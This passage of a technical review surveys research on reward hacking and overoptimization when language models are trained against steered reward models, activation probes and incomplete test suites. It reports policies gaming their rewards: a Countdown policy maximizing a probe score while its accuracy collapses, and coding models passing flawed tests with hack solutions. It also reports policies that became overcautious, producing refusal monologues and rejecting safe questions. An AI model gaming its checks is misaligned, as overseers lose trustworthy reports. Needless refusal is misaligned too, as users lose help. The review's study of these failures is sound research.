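| C | 2, 1, 5 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

The unsteered scorer gives the padded response, B, the highest score. Adding 2 units of the length direction raises every score by 1.6, which leaves the ranking and the GRPO advantages unchanged. Removing the length direction drops B to last place, but the formatted response, C, now scores highest. B's advantage goes from +1.02 to −1.22, and C's from +0.34 to +1.22. The advantage of the best response, A, goes from −1.36 to 0, so training stops pushing it down but doesn't push it up.

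No removal strength puts A first. C scores higher than B once the strength passes one sixth, and A scores lower than C at every strength because the two are equally long. Removing formatting as well would leave scores of 3, 2 and 2 and put A first. That works if the designers know about formatting, have a direction for it, and haven't missed a fourth feature.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that scores responses along several learned dimensions. It normalizes each dimension within the group before adding them up, so that an extreme value on one dimension counts for less. Doing this to the three features above, with the same weights, gives A an advantage of +0.49, B +0.07 and C −0.57. This puts the good response first without removing anything, but only because quality has the largest weight and each exploit gains on a single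 dimension. In a comparison of unsteered reward models, a policy trained this way from Llama 3 8B won 56.5 percent of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 41.9 percent for GRPO with a conventional reward model of the same size.

### Does the pressure move to another feature?

The table offers three fixed responses. A policy in training can shift its whole distribution, and whether it ends up with more formatting depends on how the features vary together. Suppose they follow a joint Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, with covariance matrix Σ. The ideal KL-penalized policy then moves the average features by Σw/β. Deleting the weight on length changes average formatting by

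−Cov(format, length) × (weight on length) / β

If length and formatting are independent, formatting doesn't change. If longer responses tend to have less formatting, as in the table, formatting rises. If they tend to have more, formatting falls, so the edit improves both length and formatting.

If developers fix the distance from the reference policy instead of β, removing length lets the policy move further along the other features. With independent features of equal variance and the weights above, the gains in quality and formatting each increase by 23 percent. Lamparth and colleagues would call this a *contaminated success*, because true reward rises while another unwanted feature moves. They reserve *reward bias substitution* for cases where an unwanted feature moves and true reward stays level or falls, and *overcorrection* for cases where true reward falls and no other unwanted feature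 moves.

They also measured substitution in a real training run, using GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens of response and ran four random seeds at each of three values of λ. As λ went from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered the run a success. With λ at 0, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before GRPO training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

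The covariance formula suggests why. Hedges take up words, so a length penalty also penalizes hedging, and a policy that hedges less sounds more confident. But this experiment changed the final score and did not steer the reward model. A token penalty rewards brevity, whereas removing a length direction only stops rewarding length. The run shows that redirection happens under ordinary GRPO, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a steered scorer.

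Other features are also correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. Changing how much a scorer rewards length could therefore change how often a policy flatters people, though sycophancy did not change measurably in the GRPO runs.

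### When the responses no longer resemble the examples

All of this assumes that v goes on meaning "length". Researchers compute v from responses that existed before training, and training produces new ones.

A direction can be exactly right on the old responses and useless on the new ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reward model encodes a response of length ℓ as the activation (ℓ, 0.1(ℓ − 4)²), so the representation of length is curved, and its head adds the two entries to get the score. The researchers have short responses of length 3 and long ones of length 5. Their activations are (3, 0.1) and (5, 0.1), which differ by (2, 0), so the length direction is (1, 0). After the researchers remove this direction, responses of length 3, 4 and 5 score 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The correlation between score and length is zero on these responses, so the score passes the audit. But a response of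 length 12 scores 6.4, and if the policy drifts that far, each additional unit of length raises the score by more than the last.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a gap between audited responses and the policy's own. An edit that reduces the reward's dependence on a feature to zero on the audited responses will generally not reduce it to zero on the policy's responses.

Fein and colleagues provide some evidence on how steered reward models behave on data other than that used to compute the direction. They computed a length direction from school mathematics solutions, then removed it while scoring the broader RewardBench2. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute's model. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as the edit undoing an excessive penalty on long answers, which the model had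 shown in mathematics. But the model already scored longer responses higher on RewardBench2, so the same edit may have corrected a bias in mathematics and increased one on RewardBench2. For their best-of-64 test on open-ended prompts, they computed new directions from open-ended responses instead of reusing the mathematical one. The same issue would arise repeatedly in a training run, because the policy's responses change as it learns.

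A related problem occurs in steered text generation, where side effects can grow on new kinds of prompts even when the intended effect holds. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fitted steering methods on one set of examples and tested them on prompts in English and four other languages. With the difference-of-means method on Gemma-2-2B, the target concept came through equally well in English and in the other languages, with gains of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, the loss of relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance suffered more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods. A check on the intended effect alone would have missed this damage. In a judge, such side effects would appear as errors in the scores, though none of these models was acting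 as a judge, and a change of language is a different kind of shift from the one that training causes.

### Steering too hard

Across the adjustable methods that Yang and colleagues tested, stronger expression of the target concept generally came with a greater combined loss of fluency, task performance and safety. None of the activation-steering methods achieved a better trade-off than a well-written prompt.

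For scorers, the clearest measurement comes from Fein and colleagues, who also tried removing the confidence directions at strength 1.5. This subtracts one and a half times the component along each direction, leaving a component half the original size that points the opposite way. Before removal, four of the five reward models showed some calibration, with correlations between confidence and correctness of 0.07 to 0.35. At strength 1.5, those four correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.06. The model that had gained most from full removal, reaching 0.39, fell to 0.01. GRPO would still have turned these models' scores into advantages of the usual size, and nothing in the training loop would have shown that the scores no longer carried information about confidence.

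### How the proxy and the true reward come apart

To plot what happens as optimization grows, researchers need a measure of how much optimization there has been. They usually take the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty, in units called nats. For best-of-n there is a simple bound:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. A random response from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere in that policy's ranking by score, so its rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the right-hand side of the formula is the KL divergence between these two distributions. Many papers treated this as the exact divergence between the policies until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*,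 proved that it is only an upper bound. For instance, if a model can give just two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The bound is close when the n samples rarely repeat. It holds for any scorer, including a steered one, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

To extend the earlier example to true quality, suppose that quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and that one response in a thousand contains the odd phrase. Those responses have average quality, but the judge always gives them the top score. It ranks all other responses correctly. These figures follow from those assumptions.

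| n | KL bound (nats) | Exploit chosen | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 12.0% | 2.28 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 22.6% | 2.19 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 64.1% | 1.17 |

The score of the chosen response rises with each row of the table, but its quality peaks at around n = 128 and then falls, so a developer who tracked only the score would miss the decline.

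Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this pattern well known in 2023. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller proxies on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Their work left open how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a law for that. If true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

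σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization raises the ceiling only until K reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point the policy has used up what the comparisons could teach it about quality.

Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent, so it is more certain that the peaks grow slowly than that they follow the square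 root. Increasing the data 500-fold, across the full range tested, raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

The formula would give a scorer built from 130 labeled examples a very small budget. But it can't be applied directly to a steered judge, because it assumes that all information about the reward comes from the comparisons, and a steered judge also draws on what the underlying model learned in pretraining. Aouad and colleagues also used samples from a frozen policy and left tests with policy training for later.

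True reward doesn't always decline under best-of-n: if it and the score are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated, it keeps rising with n, only more slowly than the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, however, cites a result that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and related methods. In the table, the decline comes from a rare response with an extreme score, so the important unknown for a steered scorer is whether steering creates such responses.

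### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Staying close to the reference policy limits the damage. The argument that caps the gain in true reward at σ√(2K) also caps the loss, so under the same Gaussian assumption, a policy 1.84 nats from its reference can't have lost more than 1.92 standard deviations of true reward. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence largely preserves the reference model's capabilities.

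The 1.84-nat limit doesn't control which responses the policy makes more likely. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a thousand responses. Best-of-16 selects it at most 1.6 percent of the time, because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. That cap follows from the bounds on Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). A trained policy has no such cap. If it diverged from the reference policy only by using the exploit more often, it could use the exploit in about 36 percent of its responses within the same 1.84 nats. A steered scorer that looks safe under best-of-16 may therefore fail in a training run that ends at the same KL divergence.

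With a penalty of weight β instead of a fixed budget, the ideal policy uses this exploit in half its responses once the exploit outscores ordinary responses by 6.9β. Scores from a judge that reports a probability of "Yes" can't differ by more than 1, so any β above 0.145 keeps the exploit below half, whatever steering does to the judge. A linear reward head has no maximum score, so it offers no such guarantee. But a β this high suppresses an excellent response just as strongly if the reference policy writes it only once in a thousand tries. These thresholds apply to the raw score, and GRPO's normalization changes the effective size of the penalty from group to group.

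In experiments, the KL penalty helps but doesn't solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty with β = 0.02 throughout the runs in which TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with increasing amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the policy's performance of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A moderate KL penalty raised the reinforcement learning correlation to 0.67. Umer and colleagues adjust the penalty during training. They track how the variation in scores divides among their reward model's dimensions, and when one dimension's share grows too far beyond its starting value, they reduce its weight and increase β until the balance returns. A scorer that outputs a single number,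 steered or not, has no such breakdown to track.

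## Does the policy learn to exploit a reward read from its activations?

The odd phrase that took over a policy in the last two sections was an invented example, but *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a real case of a policy exploiting its reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a small language model with a probe's score as its only reward. After 100 steps, the probe rated almost every response as correct, but the share that were actually correct had fallen from 57 to 32 percent.

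In the training runs described here, researchers compute the reward by passing the finished text through a copy of the policy and reading the copy's activations, rather than reading the policy's activations as it writes. Some freeze the copy, so the policy can affect the reward only through its wording, and others update the copy during training.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives three or four numbers and a target, and has to write an equation that uses each number once to reach the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The model writes its reasoning, a marker that ends the reasoning, and then an answer. A verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no equation.

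In a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on this task with 100 RLOO steps on the verifier's score. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to the layer-16 activation at the closing marker to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct. The probe's AUROC on held-out problems was 0.98. Choosing the response it ranked highest out of sixteen raised accuracy to 67.0 percent, from 54.9 percent for the model's first response.

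Next they used the probe's probability of correctness as the only reward and ran another 100 RLOO steps. They still logged the verifier's score but didn't train on it. They took the activations from a copy of the policy, which they reloaded from the latest checkpoint at each round. One run started from the verifier-trained model and the other from the earlier model, which had received only supervised training on worked solutions.

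| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe score | Verifier-trained start: verifier accuracy | Supervised start: probe score | Supervised start: verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Both runs ended with the probe's output near its maximum and the policy worse at arithmetic than at the start. In a separate evaluation that counted only the first answer in each response, accuracy fell from 55.0 to 23.6 percent in the first run and from 29.0 to 7.3 percent in the second.

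In the run from the verifier-trained model, the probe score and the accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps, and a developer who checked at step 20 would have found accuracy slightly up. In the other run, accuracy had already fallen by a third by then. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this difference to the probe's training data, which came from the verifier-trained model and so resembled the policy's early responses only in the first run. That is plausible, but there was only one run of each kind, and the two starting models differ in other ways. For instance, reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, so the verifier-trained model may have taken longer to produce text that the probe wrongly scored highly.

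The KL penalty did little to constrain either run. Its weight β was 0.001, at which the ideal policy multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, for every 0.01 increase in its probe score. In the previous section's calculation, a score between 0 and 1 required a β of 0.145 to keep an exploit that starts in one of every thousand responses from reaching half of them.

### What the probe was paying for

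Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase in the reasoning to see how the text had changed. These included "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps, and self-approving words such as "verified" and "perfect". Three or more of the seven appeared in 15 percent of the verifier-trained model's responses and in every response from the policy trained on the probe from the supervised start. On the puzzle above, that policy opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and comes to 137.

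In the verifier-trained model's responses, the phrase count correlated with correctness at 0.32, because responses that set out their reasoning tidily were more often right. Few of those responses were tidy but wrong or untidy but right, so a probe could fit them without separating tidiness from correct arithmetic. After the policy was trained on the probe, the correlation was 0.03.

The evidence for this explanation is a comparison of phrase counts with those of the verifier-trained model. Because this run started from the supervised model instead, the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise happened during the run. A more direct test would be to insert the phrases into otherwise unchanged reasoning and check whether the probe score goes up.

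The explanation for the other run, which contains the fall from 57 to 32 percent, is weaker. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe its exploit as rambling, meaning that the policy wrote many answers one after another. But the probe reads the activation at the marker that closes the reasoning. In this kind of language model, later tokens can't affect the activation of an earlier one, so extra answers after the marker can't have raised the score. According to an appendix, the model's habit of giving several answers also came from a mismatch in the evaluation code, and the training sampler cut responses off at the first answer. Something in the reasoning must have earned the reward in that run, but nobody has identified it.

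The reward also ignores the answer, because the probe's score is fixed before the answer begins. A policy that reasons in a style the probe scores highly earns the same reward whether it then writes 97 − 46 + 11 or nonsense. The probe predicts correctness well as long as good reasoning leads to good answers, but training on its prediction removes the incentive to follow good reasoning with a good answer. A steered judge that reads the complete reply avoids this problem, though it could reward stock phrases just as readily.

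The same probe could work as a selector because best-of-16 has the cap described in the previous section, and because the frozen policy wasn't adapting to the probe. The 12-point gain shows that the probe ranked ordinary responses well, but it didn't indicate what 100 steps of training would do.

### Designs that keep the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried reducing the probe's influence on the reward. In one design, they multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 whatever its probe score. After 100 steps of this training, starting from the supervised model, the policy got 61.1 percent of first answers right, compared with 58.3 percent with the verifier alone. That difference is within chance when one response is counted per problem (p ≈ 0.18), so the useful finding is that accuracy didn't collapse.

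The cap doesn't remove the incentive to raise the probe score. Suppose a tidy correct reply earns its full probe score of 0.95, and a terse correct reply earns its full score of 0.05. Training then favors the tidy style among correct replies. A wrong reply full of stock phrases, with a probe score of 0.99, earns 0.099, which is more than the terse correct reply earns. Such cases should be rare if the probe is accurate, but the probe lost its accuracy in the first experiment.

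A second design uses the probe to choose which responses the policy learns from. The policy generates eight responses, and the update uses only the four that the probe scores highest. Their rewards come only from the verifier. A wrong response with a high probe score is therefore likely to be selected and then get a low reward. If the selected four also include a correct response, training makes the wrong one less likely.

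First-answer accuracy was 59.8 percent, again too close to 58.3 percent to count as an improvement. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, and Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the result as a policy that commits early and gets it right. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9 percent of responses contained no answer, so the change in behavior wasn't entirely good.

The third design puts the probe into the baseline, the quantity that RLOO subtracts from each reward. In place of the other responses' average reward, the training code subtracts their average probe score:

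Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) × Σ pⱼ, summed over the responses other than i

where rᵢ is the verifier's score for response i and pⱼ is the probe's score for response j. A response's own probe score never enters its own advantage, so there is nothing to gain by raising it. On average over many samples, the update is the same as in ordinary RLOO. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but ran no comparison, so the argument for this design is purely theoretical.

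The argument holds for the average update, but a bad probe could still do damage by adding noise. If one response in four is correct and the probe gives all four 0.99, the correct response has an advantage of 0.01 and the wrong ones have −0.99. With the usual baseline, the advantages are 1 and −0.33. Averaged over many groups, the two baselines give the same update, but with the probe the policy learns almost entirely by making its sampled responses less likely, which is slower and less stable.

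Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from these results that, in general, outcomes improve as the policy's "gradient access" to the probe shrinks. The presence of a verifier could also explain the results, since only the design without one failed. In every other design, the verifier still determines whether an answer is good, and the probe can only adjust the details. If the verifier made the difference, these designs offer little for open-ended writing or advice, where developers have no verifier and a probe reward would be most tempting.

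### Did the probe direction start to steer?

Before using the probe as a reward, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether its direction could steer the verifier-trained model. They added a multiple of the direction to the layer-16 activation at the closing marker, let the model write its answer, and compared the accuracy with that from a random direction of the same length. The probe direction did no better than the random one. A direction can therefore predict correctness almost perfectly and still have no measurable effect on accuracy when added. Similarly, the sycophancy probes of Genadi and colleagues detected sycophancy but did not steer it well.

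They repeated the test after the first probe-reward run and concluded that the direction had become partly causal. The table gives the share of correct answers when the added vector is as long as the average activation.

| Model | No steering | Probe direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe reward | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.577 |
| After the probe reward | 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.170 |

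The claim depends on the 8.3-point gap between the last two figures in the bottom row. Most of that gap comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points compared with no steering, while the probe direction raised it by only 1.6 points. The test used about 97 partial responses. If they are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 5.8 points, so the gap is roughly 1.4 standard errors, and a difference of that size often occurs by chance.

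Results at the other steering strengths don't support the effect. At twice the strength, the probe direction did 5.2 points worse than the random one. On the earlier model, at half strength, it had done 7.2 points worse, and Yeung and Ramaswamy treated that difference as noise. They included a sensible control, a second direction related to correctness that training had not rewarded, and its effect was −1.5 points. But the difference between +8.3 and −1.5 is only about 1.2 standard errors. Training on a probe may well give its direction some influence over behavior. Testing a few hundred more partial responses and several random directions would show whether it did here.

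### Two meanings of gradient access

"Gradient access" is easy to misread. In the Countdown experiments it means that the probe's score enters the reward. It does not mean that the training algorithm differentiates through the probe. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two cases in a formula. Let c(y) be a cost read from the activations that a response y produces. If those activations belong to the policy itself, the gradient of the average cost has two parts:

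average of c(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) + average of ∇ c(y)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes penalized responses less likely without changing how the model processes any given response. The second part changes the weights so that the same words produce activations with a lower penalty. An algorithm includes the second part only if it backpropagates through the activations and the probe.

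RLOO and GRPO include only the first, because policy-gradient methods never backpropagate through the reward, as *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* notes. So the collapse on Countdown occurred even though no gradient flowed through the probe. A developer who took "no gradient access" to mean a score detached from backpropagation would have considered that reward safe.

In the Countdown runs, the policy could still have influenced the probe indirectly. The reading copy was reloaded at each round, so any change in how the policy processed text soon carried over to the activations the probe read. Such changes could have raised some responses' scores by accident, and training would then have reinforced those responses. The template counts suggest that the scores depended mostly on wording, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of changes in processing.

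Fel and colleagues prevented that form of exploitation by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the starting model. They computed a direction from the difference between activations on harmful and safe answers, read it at layer 19 of the frozen copy, and used the reading as the entire reward. The only other term in the training objective was a KL penalty toward a teacher model. The policies were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. In short runs, the policies became much less harmful and stayed fairly useful.

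In long runs, however, answers to harmful requests grew to the 256-token limit, after 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. These answers were moralizing monologues or chains of refusal phrases, some of them ungrammatical. The two policies also answered only 40 and 58 percent of a set of safe questions that sound alarming, down from 98 percent each before training. Each result comes from a single run.

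This failure differs from the one on Countdown, where the probe's own target, correctness, got worse. Here a separate judge still rated the answers as almost entirely harmless, so the direction still tracked harm. The policy learned to give answers that were harmless but useless, and the reward didn't penalize this. In both cases the text changed in ways the designers hadn't wanted, and freezing the reading model didn't prevent it. A steered judge is normally frozen too, so the long runs are the closer parallel, though the judge's score depends on all of its later computation, not on one direction.

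### A direction that steers sycophancy but fails as a penalty

A correctness probe that can't steer might be an unfair test of steering directions. Another Stanford student project, from 2026, used a direction that does steer, a persona vector for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vector is the difference in average activation between answers written under instructions to please the user and answers written under instructions to be honest. Adding twice this vector at layer 20 raised a judge's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, and the text remained coherent.

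The student trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps on science questions with two options. In each prompt the user says, "I'm pretty sure the answer is" and names the wrong one. The fullest version of the reward was

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (judge's score / 100) − (projection in standard deviations from its average)

where the judge is a second language model that rates how far the reasoning defers to the user's belief. The base model, with the trained weights switched off, supplied the activations for the projection. The table compares policies trained on this reward and on simpler ones with the original model, over 200 held-out questions.

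| Reward | Correct answers (points) | Judge's deference score (points) | Projection (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 | −3.0 | −0.03 |
| Correctness and judge, first seed | +5.0 | −4.4 | +0.13 |
| Correctness and judge, second seed | +8.0 | −7.5 | +0.10 |
| Correctness, judge and projection | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.24 |

When the reward included the projection, the projection fell by 1.24 standard deviations, but deference as scored by the judge fell by only 1.7 points, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.38). Penalizing deference through the judge alone had worked better on both deference and accuracy.

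Part of the problem is that the projection has no limit, while correctness and the judge's penalty can each change the reward by at most 1. A wrong reply with a low enough projection therefore outscores a correct one, as in the first section's arithmetic example. A smaller weight on the projection might have let the other terms matter, but the student tried only one weight.

Scale doesn't explain everything, because the projection fell a long way, and if it measured deference, deference should have fallen too. The steering test showed that moving activations along the vector makes the model write sycophantic text. But the vector works as a penalty only if text that produces a low projection is also less sycophantic. Suppose the projection equals the amount of deference minus twice the amount of dry technical wording. Steering along the vector could still produce flattery, but a policy could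 lower its projection by 2 by adding one unit of dry wording, without deferring any less.

The vector was also tested under different conditions from those it was used in. The steering test used open-ended questions and a general sycophancy score that measured flattery and agreement. On the multiple-choice task, that score was near zero even when the model agreed with a wrong belief, so the student wrote a new rubric for deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement have nearly perpendicular directions in another Qwen model, and a vector built from instructions to please the user probably mixes the two. The steering test also raised the score from only 4, and a starting score that low leaves almost no room to see whether the vector can reduce sycophancy.

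The fall of 1.24 standard deviations comes from the trained policy's own activations. When the base model reads the same responses, the fall is 0.91 standard deviations, so about 73 percent of the shift comes from the text and the rest from how the trained policy processes it. The policy couldn't have been rewarded for the second part, since the base model computed the reward, so that part must be a side effect of learning to write differently. Someone monitoring the trained policy with the same vector would therefore see a larger improvement than the change in the text accounts for.

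The run with the projection penalty used one seed, one trait and one layer. It shows that a direction with a strong causal effect on behavior can make a poor reward, but not how often that happens.

### Selecting robot actions by internal features

Selection can fail in a similar way even when the policy's weights don't change. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment with Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in a simulator. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations and found features that tracked the task and its stages and were somewhat related to success. At each point, they sampled several short action sequences and executed the one that scored highest on these features.

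The selected actions scored much higher on the features than randomly chosen ones, but selection by features succeeded in one of the four test episodes. Selecting at random, or by random features, also succeeded once. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' sampling procedure without selection by features succeeded in three.

Four episodes are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even the difference between four successes and one has a p-value of about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Random selection did equally badly, so the features may not have caused the harm. Switching between sampled action sequences could have disrupted the robot instead. The safer conclusion is that the internal score rose a lot without a visible gain in success. That is a weaker result than the one on Countdown, where success declined as the score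 rose.

### What a policy learns about its reward

A policy can find all of these exploits by trial and error, without knowing anything about its reward. A larger model might also work out what the scorer accepts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of this in coding models. Their reward was the share of tests a program passed, and it didn't use activations. The test suite was incomplete and had three known loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. They measured true success with a complete suite that wasn't used in training.

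When Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, its pass rate on the incomplete test suite rose to 0.86. True success peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, the same rise and fall as in the overoptimization curve. By the end, about 65 percent of solutions were hacks, which passed the incomplete suite and almost entirely failed the complete one.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. These questions, which they call "direct probes", are ordinary prompts. Two other language models graded the replies. The researchers also built a direction for each ability from the difference in activations between high-graded and low-graded cases. The table gives the training step at which each ability appeared.

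| Ability | In activations | In replies to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the gap | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began only at about step 164. The replies also helped forecast it. Among checkpoints where under 5 percent of solutions were hacks, those with high scores on all three questions had a hack rate of 37 percent twenty steps later, and those with low scores had a rate of 5 percent. The questions mention a limited test suite, so the replies don't show that the model would have thought of one unprompted. But the wording stayed the same throughout training, so it can't account for the rise.

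Removing the three directions from the model's activations while it wrote code lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy without a test suite hardly changed, at 0.59 compared with 0.61. This is evidence that the model uses what the directions represent. Removing them is not a good fix for hacking, though, because it also led to fewer partly correct solutions and more ordinary failures.

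The model kept its ability to hack after it had mostly stopped hacking. When Beigi and colleagues switched it from the flawed test suite to the complete one, its hack rate dropped from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, but its scores on the questions didn't change. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed suite, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. If rewards read from activations behave similarly, a developer who replaces an exploited probe and later reuses it should expect the old exploit to return quickly.

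That condition is far from certain. The model put the test-suite loophole into words, but a projection onto a vector has no rule that a policy could state, so a policy may never represent it in the same way. Model size also matters. In the same coding setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely hacked (8 percent) and did poorly on the questions.

But the Countdown policy was a third of that size and had pushed its probe score to 0.95 by step 60. The form of the reward probably explains this. A test suite gives no extra reward until a loophole works, and a small model may never find one. A probe gives every response a slightly different score, so the policy can move toward the exploit through small changes in wording, each of which raises the reward a little. A steered judge that reports a probability of "Yes" also gives graded scores, so a policy could learn to exploit it in the same way.

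## When has rewarding an internal signal improved the intended behavior?

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to correct its own hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Combined with other probes that flag doubtful claims, the trained model produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations. Other projects have used internal signals to reduce cheating on programming tests and to raise accuracy in mathematics. Like the rewards that failed in the previous section, all of these are direction rewards or closely related to them. None comes from a steered scorer.

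### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, developed Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). The method starts with about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Gemma answered the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out every checkable claim and looked it up on the web. Gemini labeled 65 percent of the about 5 million claims as supported and 23 percent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

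The team trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations. The probes are small attention networks that read layer 20, and sometimes layer 30 as well, so they can detect patterns that a single steering direction can't. A localization probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives the passage again in a separate prompt. It then generates a decision to maintain, retract or correct the claim, along with a short continuation that carries out the decision. In one published example, Gemma's output had described Babe Ruth as a 12-time World Series champion, and the trained policy added that he won 7 titles.

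The remaining two probes supply the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. Before training, only 15 percent of Gemma's attempts to correct an unsupported claim succeeded, and 73 percent missed the error. Retractions are easier, and 69 percent of Gemma's retractions were good. The correction probe learned from 489,260 attempts graded by Gemini, about 357,000 of which were failed fixes.

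During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each continuation and provides the activations for the reward probes. The same copy, prompted as a judge, checks whether the text is legible and relevant. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the product of these judgments and the probe's score, but the detailed rules work more like a series of gates.

| Continuation | Reward |
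|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, refers to the correction exercise, or does something other than the stated action | 0 |
| Acceptable correction | Probe's probability of success, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Acceptable correction that fails a stricter test of detail | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Acceptable retraction | 0.65 × (probe's probability of success − λ), with the bracket kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

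λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40 percent of the acceptable interventions. If λ is 0.1 and both probes output 0.8, a detailed correction receives a reward of 0.8 and a retraction receives about 0.46. Without an adjustment like this, the policy could collect easy rewards by retracting everything.

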